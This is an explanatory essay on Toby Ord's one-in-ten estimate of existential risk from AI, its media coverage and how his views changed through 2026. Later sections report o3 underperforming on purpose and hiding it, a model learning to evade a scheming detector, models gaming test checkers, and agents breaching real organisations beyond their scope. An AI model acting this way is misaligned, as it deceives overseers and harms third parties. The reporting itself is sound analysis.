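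Others made the same change in milder forms. Raines (2020), in *How to avoid extinction*, a review for the foreign-policy institute Chatham House, said the book explores the very simple question of how to avoid human extinction. *Defending the Far Future* (2020), in Australian Book Review, described Ord's subject as the extinction of the human species. People close to Ord did it too. Wiblin and colleagues introduced the figure in their published interview as humanity's chance of "being extinguished this century". *The Precipice book review*, by a member of an effective altruism reading group, called it the probability of human extinction.

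Ord bears some of the responsibility. He told Lofthouse that the one in six was "the chance we don't get through the next hundred years", and that there was a very appreciable chance "that this is the end". In the same interview he defined an existential risk as one that kills everybody or causes an unrecoverable collapse, leaving out dystopia. He gave Globes the full definition, including a terrible world government that nobody could ever remove, but the newspaper's chart caption still described his numbers as the probabilities that various threats would wipe out humanity.

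Equating existential catastrophe with extinction is a much more serious mistake for AI than for asteroids. It hardly matters for an asteroid, because one that destroyed humanity's potential would probably do it by killing nearly everyone. Ord had told Wiblin and colleagues that he wasn't claiming AI was an extinction risk, since a system in control might keep people alive. Less than three weeks later, Axios listed AI as one of the two dangers he thought most likely to cause "plausible human extinction".

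A second mistake appears in *Philosopher Toby Ord on Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, a seminar report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Lacey wrote that Ord gives humanity a one in six chance of going extinct within a hundred years "if we don't move to reduce these threats". But Ord's one in six already assumes that people will respond, and his business-as-usual figure was about one in three. Lacey's version therefore understates the danger of doing nothing, and it also overstates the chance of extinction. *The Precipice book review* reports both numbers but says the one in six assumes "radical collective action", which is a stronger assumption than Ord's.

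The figures appeared like this in eight of these places:

| Source | Date | How it described the one in six | Figure for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education | February 2020 | not mentioned | none |
| Chivers | March 2020 | chance that humanity won't survive | one in 20, from the survey |
| Axios | March 2020 | existential catastrophe | none |
| Lofthouse | April 2020 | chance that "we don't get through" | one in 10 |
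| Vox (description) | April 2020 | complete extinction | none |
| AlterNet | 2020 | existential catastrophe | one in 10 |
| *The Precipice book review* | undated | human extinction | none in its opening summary |
| Lacey | undated | human extinction, if people don't act | none |

Academic reviewers were more careful. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews opened with Ord's one-in-six estimate and called it the chance of an existential catastrophe.

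### The New York Review of Books

The New York Review of Books published one of the fullest accounts of the AI estimate in its issue of 25 February 2021, almost a year after the launch. The reviewer began with the one-in-six estimate, then went through Ord's dangers in turn, ending with AI at one in ten. He correctly described the AI estimate as the chance that a misaligned system takes control from humanity. In a footnote he wrote that, "as far as I can tell", the estimate came from multiplying a 50 percent chance that AI surpasses human intelligence by a one in five chance that the result is catastrophic. Ord gave the same two factors in his interview with Wiblin and colleagues.

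He named Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Marvin Minsky and Stephen Hawking as people who shared Ord's fear of AI, to show that Ord was "hardly eccentric". Only Minsky was an AI researcher. Etzioni had dismissed this kind of support, and Ord's own examples, Russell and Legg, would have made the point better.

The reviewer also based a calculation on the one in six estimate. He assumed that every century of civilisation has the same value, *V*, and the same risk. If humanity has a one in six chance of ending in each century, it can expect to last six centuries, so its future is worth 6*V*. Halving the risk permanently would raise this to 12*V*. Removing every danger that people create would leave only natural risks, at one in 10,000 per century, and raise it to 10,000*V*. The reviewer thought this made Ord's view absurd, because each reduction in risk makes the future longer and so justifies even bigger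 sacrifices. He joked that people would end up spending everything on safety and then wrapping themselves in bubble wrap.

The huge gains depend on the word "enduringly", which the reviewer used when he set up the example. Suppose people halve the risk for this century only, and it then returns to one in six. With the same method of counting, the expected future is

1 + (11/12 × 6) = 6.5

centuries instead of six. The gain is half a century's worth of value, where a permanent reduction would give six centuries' worth. Ord's table says nothing about later centuries, so a calculation that runs his figure forward for ever needs an extra assumption. Ord does hope for a lasting reduction, but he doesn't claim that any single measure would bring it about.

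The reviewer's other complaint was that Ord's way of thinking makes people worry less about climate change, which will certainly do great harm, and more about "notional threats" that could end humanity, such as rogue AI, "however unlikely" they are. But Ord doesn't think a catastrophe from AI is unlikely. If he is right about the one in ten, people alive today have good reason to care, whatever they think about the value of the distant future. The reviewer disputes that probability when he calls the threat notional, but he gives no argument for a lower one. His complaint is stronger on climate change, which Ord's table gives a hundredth of the weight of AI even though it could kill or displace millions of people.

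The reviewer preferred an argument from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler to Ord's moral case. Scheffler holds that much of what people do now would lose its point if they knew humanity would soon die out. Someone searching for a cure for cancer, for example, depends on there being later generations to benefit. This gives the living a reason of their own to prevent extinction, but a limited one, since few people would abandon their work because humanity might end in a billion years. The argument also doesn't settle whether work done for later generations would keep its point if humanity survived but lost control to an AI system that made every important decision.

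### Writing for the United Nations

Ord reached the UN directly through his earlier work on poverty. The UN Development Programme, which ranks countries by health, education and income, included his short piece *Existential risks to humanity* in its 2020 *Human Development Report*. In an announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute, Ord said he was glad to "start up a conversation" connecting existential risk with human development. He thought the UN already did a lot about single dangers such as nuclear weapons and disease, but less about existential risk as a whole.

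Ord certainly contributed to the report, but his effect on the rest of it is harder to establish. The radio station WAER (2020) quoted Achim Steiner, the head of the Development Programme, as writing that "the dominant risk to our survival is ourselves". This is very close to Ord's claim that anthropogenic risks now far exceed natural ones. But the station's examples of the danger were hurricanes, wildfires and dying species. The report's theme was the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch in which human activity shapes the planet, and climate and wildlife researchers had reached the same conclusion independently. Steiner may have taken the idea from Ord, but he could also have got it from their work.

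The Nuclear Threat Initiative's seminar was another direct contact with policy, as its host was Ernest Moniz, the organisation's chief executive and a former US energy secretary. Ord suggested that the world might begin by spending 1 percent of its income on existential risk. The New York Review of Books put current spending at less than a thousandth of a percent. Lacey reported Ord's estimate of one in a thousand for nuclear war, the organisation's own subject, and his view that unaligned AI was the greatest danger, but she didn't give his one-in-ten estimate for AI.

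### Boris Johnson's speech

The best-known political use of the book was in Boris Johnson's speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2021, when he was British prime minister. He quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as saying that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble" (Johnson, 2021, *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*).

Johnson also borrowed Ord's comparison of humanity to an adolescent. He began by saying that an average mammal species lasts about a million years and that humanity has been around for 200,000, which makes it sixteen on the scale of an eighty-year life. Ord had told Lofthouse the year before that humanity was like an adolescent "risking the whole of our future for the next ten minutes". Johnson built the speech around this idea. He told the delegates that it was time for humanity to grow up, and hoped that the coming climate summit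 in Glasgow would be its sixteenth birthday.

Johnson, though, used the idea to ask governments to promise deeper cuts in emissions, and warned that people would make the planet "effectively uninhabitable" long before their million years were up. Ord thinks climate change is very unlikely to do this, and puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from it over the next century at one in a thousand. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because Johnson was talking about a far longer period. But he applied an image from a book about many dangers to one that the book ranks well below AI. He gave no probability, didn't mention the book's title, and mentioned AI only once, as a way to improve food production.

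The UK government had planned this message and gave journalists the passage in advance, including the quotation from Ord, in a press release titled *PM to tell UN: It's time for humanity to grow up and address climate change*. The Jersey Evening Post then reported the line as part of Johnson's new "eco focus", a change from his earlier scepticism about climate change. Readers who knew Ord only from this coverage would have thought he was an environmental philosopher.

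Nobody has publicly explained how the line got into the speech. Times Higher Education had reported that the prime minister's office had consulted Ord in connection with his work on health and poverty, so people there may already have known him. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, Ord counted the speech among the signs that the world was starting to take existential risk seriously. The speech is good evidence that the book had reached the top of the British government, but no evidence that anyone there had accepted his figure for AI.

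### Reports on extreme risks

Ord had a larger part in *Future Proof* (2021), a report he co-wrote that urged the British government to prepare better for extreme risks. As a co-author he certainly influenced its contents, so the report can't show that anyone else agreed with him.

Ord's influence on two other documents of that year is harder to trace. A House of Lords committee held an inquiry into how Britain plans for extreme risks, but Covid-19 had just shown how unprepared a government could be, which would have been reason enough for an inquiry without Ord's book. In September 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, a plan for the UN's future that called for more work on extreme risks, including existential ones. Ord may well have had some effect on it, since it appeared less than a year after his piece for the Development Programme.

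But Ord wasn't the only person pressing the subject. Cambridge University has its own research centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER's *Economist front page*, two people from the centre gave interviews for a cover story in which the Economist argued that politicians ignore far-fetched dangers and need to prepare for them. An official who began to worry about existential risk during the pandemic could have got the idea from Oxford, from Cambridge or from the news. A reference to existential risk in a government document is therefore weak evidence that its writers had read *The Precipice*, and even weaker evidence that they believed the one-in-ten estimate.

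### ChatGPT and the events of 2023

In his 2024 talk, Ord described how public and government interest in AI had changed over the previous sixteen months. He began with October 2022, when the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to keep them out of China and slow the growth of its chip industry. The restrictions were a serious attempt to control AI, but they were meant to hold back a rival.

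ChatGPT came out the following month and showed millions of people how far AI had advanced. Microsoft's Bing chatbot and OpenAI's GPT-4 followed in early 2023. In May, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, called on governments to respond to existential risks from AI. Later that month, they and many other prominent people in the field signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, soon issued a similar warning. In the autumn, President Biden signed an executive order on the safety of the most advanced AI systems, and Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute.

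Ord thought that a danger which had mostly been a subject of academic speculation was now "a major new topic in global governance". He does not give the book a role in his account of how this happened. He discusses its effect on politics only at the end of the talk, where he says that one British prime minister quoted it to the UN and another held a summit about existential risk from AI. The second was Rishi Sunak, and nothing in Ord's account connects his summit with the book.

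The timing supports this modest reading. The book had been on sale for more than two and a half years when ChatGPT appeared, and had led to a quotation in a climate speech and some contributions to reports. The big changes in AI policy came within a year of ChatGPT's release. If the book had been their main cause, some of them should have come earlier. Although the term "existential risk" came from Bostrom, the book probably helped in a smaller way, because officials who suddenly needed to understand the subject could turn to a readable account by an Oxford philosopher who had already advised governments.

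Neither the Statement on AI Risk nor the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of possible catastrophic harm, gives a probability. It would have been hard to get 28 governments to sign a declaration containing a number that nobody can verify. A warning from the people who had invented the technology required less agreement, because a government could act on it without deciding whether the risk was one in ten or one in a hundred.

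The Statement also focused the public debate on extinction. Newspapers had already replaced "existential catastrophe" with "extinction" when they reported Ord's estimate, and now some of the field's leading researchers had chosen the narrower word themselves. Since then, Ord's one in ten has appeared in a debate about whether AI will kill everyone, where it looks like a higher estimate of extinction than he ever gave.

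### The figure in 2026

By September 2026 the risk from AI was front-page news. When an Anthropic researcher quit because he feared that his company and others were building machines nobody could control, the New York Times published Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity*, on how people should weigh such fears. The article discussed AI alongside asteroids, nuclear war, disease and climate change, and cited *The Precipice* on pandemics rather than AI.

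They wrote that scientists consider the threat of a pandemic that would wipe out most human life to be "low, if not zero", and gave Ord's one in thirty as an example. One in thirty, or about 3 percent, is a strange example of a threat close to zero. It is also Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics alone, the second-highest he gives for any specific danger, while his estimate for natural pandemics is one in 10,000. They left out his estimate for AI, the subject of the article, which is in the same table and is three times as high as the one they quoted.

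For AI, they relied on the 2024 talk, which they called a recent blog post. They reported that Ord's judgement was mixed, with "lots of changes, but no clear direction in the overall risks". Ord had meant that the news since 2020 gave him no clear reason to raise or lower his estimate. Quoted without the one-in-ten estimate, the remark reads as though he couldn't decide whether AI was dangerous.

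Broad and Metz also interviewed people who thought the idea had spread through a small group. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, had been at Oxford when effective altruism was taking shape there. He said too many people now interpret every event through a story that the group has told for more than a decade. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, said people were framing the danger this way before the rise of deep learning and have hardly changed their framing since.

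Some of the agreement with Ord's one-in-ten estimate comes from his own circle. He helped to found effective altruism, took much of his argument from work that Bostrom had published by 2014, and first discussed his estimates at length with interviewers from the same movement. Some people who repeat the figure learned it from him or his friends, so their agreement adds little to his own judgement. This explanation works less well for Hinton and Bengio, who had spent their careers on deep learning and spoke out only when they saw what it could do.

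## Has Ord changed the estimate since 2020?

Ord has not published a new figure for the risk from AI. In 2024 he said that events had not clearly raised or lowered it, and in 2025 that he wasn't sure whether it had gone up or down. But he has changed his mind about much of what the figure depends on. He now expects very powerful AI far sooner than the book's numbers implied, and he thinks the systems people built are safer in some ways than the ones he had described.

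### The 2024 lecture

The question people ask Ord most often is how the risks have changed. He answered it at length in February 2024 in *The Precipice Revisited*, a lecture to an effective altruism conference. An estimate can change, he said, because people have done something that made the danger larger or smaller, or because they have learned that it was always larger or smaller than they thought.

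Both had happened with climate change. Countries were on course to emit much less carbon than the worst forecasts assumed, partly because they had acted. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range for how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming look less likely regardless of any cuts in emissions. Ord concluded that the existential risk from climate change had fallen. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire, and the field's biggest donor had stopped funding work on nuclear peace.

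Ord called the picture for AI mixed. He thought it was good that governments had begun to take the danger seriously. Researchers' move from game-playing agents to language models had both helped and hurt. The race to build advanced AI had become much worse.

When Ord finished the book, the main competitors were OpenAI and DeepMind, which were fairly small and academic. Language models need so much computing power that no laboratory could remain a nonprofit or a rich company's side project, and the corporations that paid for the computers wanted products quickly. In 2023 Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing, to compete with Google's most valuable business. Google merged its two AI laboratories and focused them on building larger models and releasing them immediately. Ord worried that companies of this size understood the danger less well than the laboratories did, and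 that they might push for riskier releases, fight regulation, and make it harder for a laboratory to stop if it thought a system was becoming too dangerous.

Ord's example of a rushed product was Bing's chatbot, which threatened a journalist over a negative story and told an AI ethics researcher it would kill them. He thought the system was imitating a character who makes threats and didn't really want revenge, but he pointed out that Microsoft had still released it.

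Ord acknowledged that his audience was probably wondering about his new numbers, but he didn't give any. He said the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had "moved that far". On that scale, anything from about 4 to 30 percent rounds to one in ten, so his opinion could have shifted a good deal without changing the published figure. But his remark that AI had "no clear direction" suggests that he didn't think the number had moved far either way within that range.

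### Two interviews in 2025

The following year, Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reminded Ord of the one-in-ten estimate and asked whether it had gone up or down. "I'm not sure," Ord said, adding that it was easier to tell for most of the other risks.

In his explanation, Ord said people had been "gifted a relatively good situation", because the easiest way to build capable AI turned out to be training it on human writing, which produced systems that weren't agents by default. Nobody had chosen this method because it was safer. He thought the biggest effects on safety had come from somewhat random features of the technology, and that people hadn't recognised this enough. But he was also very concerned about the race and saw evidence that the companies would cut corners to win it.

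In Ord's terms, most of the good news about AI was a discovery and most of the bad news was something people had done. The good news may not last, because it depends on how companies train their models, and a company can change its method whenever it finds a more profitable one. Findings about the climate are more stable, and scientists are unlikely to learn next year that carbon dioxide warms the planet twice as much as they thought.

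Ord gave no probability in November 2025 either, when the podcaster Alex O'Connor interviewed him for *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* O'Connor read him the sentence from the book in which he called AI the most speculative case for a major risk, and asked whether that was still true. Ord answered that it was "certainly less speculative now", mainly because so many leaders of the field had signed the statement on extinction. He added that some bright people in AI still think the danger is overblown, and that their view deserves respect. He said AI might stall because some ingredient of intelligence never arrives, alignment might turn out not to be so hard, or AI might be the worst thing humanity has ever done.

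The case for a risk can become less speculative without the risk becoming more likely. A doctor might guess that a patient has a 10 percent chance of a disease, then run a test that rules out some explanations and confirms others. She may still say 10 percent, but with better reasons and a narrower range. Ord may be in a similar position, though he hasn't said whether his factor-of-three uncertainty has narrowed.

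He did say something new about which dangers he has in mind. He told O'Connor that there are about four main scenarios:

- an AI system with the wrong goals takes control;
- a person takes control with AI's help, such as an elected leader with a personally loyal army of drones, or the head of an AI company;
- AI helps somebody make a weapon that could kill everyone, most obviously a disease;
- AI systems earn their own money, outcompete people at work, and end up with most of the wealth and then most of the power.

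He didn't know which of the four scenarios posed the most risk, and said that some attempts to solve one make others worse. The book had concentrated on AI seizing control. If he now considers the four about equally risky, the table's "unaligned AI" row no longer describes his worries very well. The second scenario doesn't need an unaligned system, and the weapon in the third would presumably count as an engineered pandemic. His estimate of the overall risk from AI could therefore have risen while his estimate for that row stayed the same.

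He also told O'Connor that AI poses the most risk at the moment, especially this decade, and that he couldn't say what the biggest danger would be in seventy years. In 2020 he had expected most of the one-in-ten risk from AI to come late in the century.

### Models that know what people value

The book's argument was about agents trained to win games, and the hardest step for their builders was giving them human values at all. Ord illustrated this old difficulty for 80,000 Hours with a program that might learn that a cluster of pixels disappears when another cluster hits it. Nothing in the game would teach the program what killing is, so to the program it would be like taking a knight in chess.

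Language models learn from about a trillion words, by Ord's 2024 figure, including novels and academic ethics. Russell had predicted this. Almost every page of fiction shows people doing things to other people and somebody judging them for it. Ord's example, given in 2026, was Lizzy Bennet judging Mr Darcy. A model trained on this text can usually predict whether an action would upset someone, and can often answer questions in moral philosophy well. Ord said in 2024 that the problem was no longer getting enough information about ethics into the systems, but "making them care".

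Ord argued in The Precipice that builders would fail to give AI human values, partly because nobody could write the values down and a system could not easily infer them from how people behave. Nobody has written them down, but a model can now learn a great deal about them from what people have written, including their mistakes and disagreements. This removes about half of Ord's claim. The other half was that the system would act on some poorer goal. It could still do so while knowing human values, just as a student who could pass an ethics exam might cheat in it.

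The change makes some of the older stories much less likely, though. In those, a machine carries out a simple request with terrible results because the request left out nearly everything its builders cared about. A developer can now give a model an instruction in ordinary English, and it will usually fill in the unstated parts correctly. An AI system that destroyed humanity's potential would more probably do so despite knowing what people wanted, as the system in Ord's own scenario does after it notices the mismatch.

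### Models trained to act

Ord said in 2024 that the classic scenario of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which he had used in the book, "doesn't directly apply" to language models that only predict the next word, because they aren't trying to achieve anything in the world. He thought this was very important, even though people would probably be able to turn such models into powerful agents. Companies might first build an aligned AGI that wasn't an agent and use it for safety research, or governments might outlaw advanced agents and let everyone use other AI systems.

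By the end of 2025 Ord was less hopeful, and found it "quite sad" that models had become more like agents again. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* he described how developers had caused this in two stages. They first had people rate a chatbot's replies and trained it to earn better ratings, which made it a little more deliberate, though it still thought only about what to say next. Then they trained models on long problems in mathematics and programming, rewarding them when a computer confirmed that the answer was right. Ord compared the result to a clever student who wants high marks and has stopped caring about the question. Some models, knowing which three cases a checker would use, wrote a program that handled only those three.

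He also described tests that Apollo Research and OpenAI had run on OpenAI's o3 model. The model learned that if it did too well on a task, its makers would consider it dangerous and not release it. It did badly on purpose, and the private notes it wrote while working mentioned the need to hide this. Researchers call it scheming when a system recognises that its goal differs from its user's and deceives the user because of it. The book had predicted this behaviour, but in a much more capable system.

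That gives some support to Garfinkel too. He had expected gradual progress to bring a period in which systems deceive clumsily, so that people could learn to deal with it, and OpenAI caught o3 because it could read the model's notes. But the attempt to use that opportunity went badly. According to Ord, OpenAI trained a system to detect scheming and then trained a model until the detector found none, but the model was still scheming and had learned how not to get caught. One experiment doesn't prove that other methods will fail the same way, but it is direct evidence on whether developers would remove bad goals or only the visible signs of them, which nobody could test in 2020.

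Developers can look for scheming only because models do much of their reasoning in readable English. Ord told O'Connor that this would have been shocking when the book came out, and that the safety community hadn't brought it about. The most capable design just happened to work this way. The written reasoning doesn't necessarily show everything, much as a person can act without first putting the thought into words. Developers could also easily lose this advantage. OpenAI had said it wouldn't train its models to make their written reasoning look better, since it would then stop being an honest record. By 2026 Ord thought a norm was forming among the companies, and said that whoever made the reasoning unreadable in return for a real gain in capability might have done the worst piece of research in history. He suspected companies would be giving up readable reasoning for something like a halving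 of their computing costs.

### A slower and more expensive arrival

Ord had also changed his view of how AI would improve. When a program learns Go by playing itself, nothing in the training slows its progress near the human level, and AlphaZero went straight past it. A language model learns to write what a person would write, so training improves it quickly towards human ability but then does little to take it further. In 2024 Ord thought progress might level off there, or slow down while researchers looked for other methods. He told O'Connor in 2025 that newer training with checkable answers was helping models get past that barrier in mathematics and programming.

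Another change concerned cost. By 2025 companies were getting much of their improvement from letting a model work for longer on each question, and less from training a bigger one. Training is a cost that a company pays once, but it pays for the longer work every time somebody uses the model. Ord told 80,000 Hours that, for every tenfold increase in training that a company replaces in this way, each use costs about ten times as much. Two of the past jumps between OpenAI's main models each took about a hundred times more computing. If a company got the next two jumps entirely from longer work, each use would cost

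100 × 100 = 10,000

times as much as it would have done otherwise. A system that might have done an hour of human-level work for a dollar would cost $10,000 an hour.

The book's takeover scenario involves a system that may run millions or billions of copies of itself on stolen computers. Wiblin pointed out that if each copy were this expensive, the world wouldn't have enough computers for a rebellion, and researchers could study a dangerous system for years before it was cheap enough to be widespread. Ord agreed but noted that computing has long been getting cheaper, so the expense only delays the danger. The expense of running copies is still the most concrete reason he has given for thinking that a takeover would be harder than the book suggested.

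### The July 2026 interview

Ord gave no new estimate of the risk when he returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast for *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an episode of almost three hours that he and Wiblin recorded on 2 July 2026, according to Wiblin's summary. He did use a figure of 1 percent, but only to illustrate how even a small risk matters. He argued that someone who felt 99 percent sure that AI wouldn't cause extinction would still have to expect 80 million deaths on average, more than in the Second World War.

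In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will start to transform the world, because there isn't enough evidence to pin it down. In the interview, he did give dates for the arrival of "transformative AI", by which he means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that have doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress. His middle date is 2038, and he sees about a 20 percent chance that it arrives within five years of the interview. His 80 percent interval runs from about three years to a hundred or more, with a 10 percent chance that it comes earlier and a 10 percent chance that it comes later or never.

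He defended both ends of this very wide range. AI systems keep passing tests that people had thought were the last hurdle, such as chess, Go and fluent English, and each time they turn out to lack other abilities. METR, a research organisation that tests AI, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, and that length has grown very steadily. But nobody knows what length would count as transformative, so even a perfect forecast of the trend wouldn't give a year for transformative AI. Ord also expects the growth in computing power to slow around 2030, and he suspects that some breakthroughs are still to come. Still, he couldn't rule out transformative AI arriving in as little as nine months.

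The early dates mostly depend on AI systems taking over the work of improving AI. Ord thinks this probably won't cause an explosion in capability, because research involves working out which questions to ask, and he sees little evidence that AI can do that yet. He still finds an explosion credible, and has listed four ways it would add to the danger. Capabilities could advance faster than safety work. A system with bad goals could pass them on to the successors it builds. Society could miss the milder accidents it usually learns from. The first company to get there could gain an overwhelming lead, which gives every company a reason to hurry. Still, he thinks this version is safer than the one Yudkowsky described around 2000, in which a program improves itself about a thousand times in a day with no people involved.

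Ord wants governments to agree on a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every intellectual task. He prefers the word to "pause" because a pause ends by default, while a moratorium continues until people decide to lift it. He thinks the United States and China could eventually reach such a deal and check that it is working. For instance, each might bring a million advanced chips to Geneva, test the other's, and destroy them all or hand them over for humanitarian use.

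Ord asked for nothing so drastic in the book, but this doesn't necessarily mean he has become more pessimistic, because his arguments for it don't depend on a higher estimate. One uses a risk of 1 percent. Another is that a few companies have no right to create something that would rule over everybody's descendants when most people haven't considered it, an argument that would hold even if the risk were zero.

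### Does one in ten still fit his dates?

In 2020 Ord multiplied an even chance that AI surpasses humanity within a century by a one in five chance that humanity then loses its future. He must have raised the first number since, because he now gives transformative AI an even chance of arriving within about twelve years.

His interval also limits the chance for a full century. It has to be above one half, since he expects to reach that point in 2038, and it can be no more than about nine tenths, since he leaves 10 percent for dates beyond the end of an interval that lasts a hundred years or more. Ord hasn't published the calculation that follows, and it is only an inference from his dates:

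| Chance of transformative AI within a century | Total risk if the chance of losing the future is still one in five | Chance of losing the future that would keep the total at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 70% | 14% | about 14% |
| 80% | 16% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 18% | about 11% |

The true figure is probably towards the bottom of the table. Ord first said that his interval ended at "more than 100 years" and then recalled it as "three to 100", so he must reach 90 percent at close to 100 years. If his view of what happens after such AI arrives hasn't changed, his estimate should be about 18 percent. To keep it at 10 percent, he would have to think that humanity's chance of losing its future once such AI arrives has fallen from 20 percent to about 11.

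The two sets of numbers describe slightly different events. The book's even chance was for AI that outperforms people at almost every task, and a system might do that without being able to take over the world. The 2026 definition is more demanding, which widens the gap, if anything. A takeover requires an AI system powerful enough to seize control, so every takeover falls within the smaller set of futures in which transformative AI exists, and the risk within that set must be at least as high as in the larger one.

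Ord cannot close the gap by pointing to his moratorium either. He criticises forecasters who predict when people could build such systems but ignore the chance that people will decide not to. His own dates are for when the systems will exist, so they already allow for a treaty.

He might have lowered the second number for good reasons. Models that know human values, readable reasoning, high costs and gradual progress all make it more likely that people keep control. A fall from 20 to 11 percent isn't outlandish on that evidence. But he has also said that an early arrival would catch people when they are least prepared, and he now gives early dates a lot of weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 30 percent if transformative AI comes within five years, to which he gives a 20 percent chance, and that it has a 70 percent chance of coming later in the century. The early dates alone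 would contribute 6 percentage points:

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

Later arrivals could then add only 4 percentage points if the total is to stay at 10 percent, so the risk from a later arrival would have to be below 6 percent. That would be very optimistic for someone who thinks current efforts to avoid the danger fall far short of what is needed.

The simplest explanation is that Ord hasn't recalculated the estimate. He treats one in ten as a rounded figure, and 18 percent also rounds to one in ten on his scale of powers of ten. His published number is therefore consistent with his newer dates, but only because it is so coarse. For any use that depends on the difference between 10 and 18 percent, his newer dates are a better starting point, though readers will have to make their own judgement about the rest.

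### Agents that exceeded their authority

Ord and Wiblin recorded their conversation days before the year's most relevant evidence began to appear. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

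These cases bear mainly on the book's claims that capable agents have reasons to do things their makers never wanted, and that an agent without a body can gain power over the outside world. METR investigated the July attack and reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined in. It judged that they seemed mostly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. This fairly closely matches how Ord expects trouble to start. Nobody had given the agents the goal of attacking a company, but doing so was useful for the goal they had.

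The incidents match the later steps of Ord's argument less well. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, so their developers had asked them to break into something, though not the system they broke into. People found the intrusion within days and contained it. The agents were pursuing a better score, which is very different from planning to take control of the future from humans, although Ord would say that an agent doesn't need such a plan at the beginning. The incidents show that developers couldn't reliably keep their agents within bounds in 2026, but they are much weaker evidence that people would fail to recover control from a stronger system.

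How far should this move an estimate of one in ten? Imagine again a person who thinks alignment equally likely to be easy, with a 2 percent risk, or hard, with an 18 percent risk. If she thinks that incidents like these are twice as likely in the hard case, she should now give that case two chances in three:

(2/3 × 18%) + (1/3 × 2%) ≈ 13%

If she had expected some incidents of this kind either way, which is reasonable when companies are rushing to release a new technology, she should raise her estimate only a little. A critic who began at one in a thousand would still be far below Ord.

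How people respond to the incidents may matter more than the incidents themselves, because Ord's one in ten already assumes that people will do more about the danger as warning signs appear. By 2024 he had one discouraging example in Covid-19, the biggest pandemic in a century. Experts had expected governments to spend too much on preventing the next pandemic and then lose interest, but Ord reported that the overspending never happened. Britain spent disappointingly little on defence against future pandemics, and the United States did worse. People's initial unity lasted a few months.

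In 2026 he drew a more hopeful lesson from the same pandemic. He told 80,000 Hours that in early 2020 he had followed the case numbers closely and cancelled his American book tour, but that this put him only about two weeks ahead of everybody else. Once the danger was in front of them, ordinary people didn't need a theory to want to protect themselves. He expects something similar with AI, if it improves gradually enough for people to see what is coming.

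Both lessons may be right. People reacted quickly to a disease that was already killing them, then did little to prepare for the next one. Gradual progress in AI would give them dangers they could see. But if the decisive failure comes with little warning, the outcome will depend on how much they prepared after earlier, smaller failures. After the summer's incidents OpenAI halted some of its training, and in late September six American technology companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. If the response goes no further, it will be weaker than Ord was counting on, and by his own reasoning the risk would be above one in ten.

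## How does one in ten compare with other people's estimates?

Ord's estimate is close to those of AI researchers, well above those of skilled general forecasters, and below those of most leaders in AI safety. Published figures run from Fodor's one in 2,000 to one in two or higher. They differ partly because some cover only extinction and others any permanent loss of control, and because some cover only the next three years and others have no time limit.

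### AI researchers

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and asked about the danger more directly than the 2016 survey had. In one version of the question, AI Impacts asked for the probability of "future AI advances" causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered that version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question.

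This wording is much closer to Ord's definition than "extremely bad" was. It includes futures in which people survive without power, and it isn't conditional on the machines existing, so the answers should be compared with his one in ten, not his one in five. It has no deadline, but that seems to matter little, since AI Impacts gave some respondents a version limited to a hundred years and their mean was 14.4 percent.

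The newest results, from December 2024, appeared in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026). The median had doubled to 10 percent, the same as Ord's estimate, and the mean had risen to 18.3 percent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, such as 5, 10 or 25 percent, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one round number to the next. Across three wordings of the question, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents gave 10 percent or more. If thirty of those people had answered 5 percent instead, the median would have stayed below 10 percent. The mean, which doesn't jump like this, rose by only about two percentage points.

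The mean is the fairer comparison with Ord's averaged figure, and by that measure the researchers were more worried in 2024 than he was in 2020. A quarter of them gave the worst outcomes a chance of 25 percent or more, which pulls the mean well above the median.

Only 10 percent of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts found its names. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 question and pointed to the influence of effective altruism. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, responds to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

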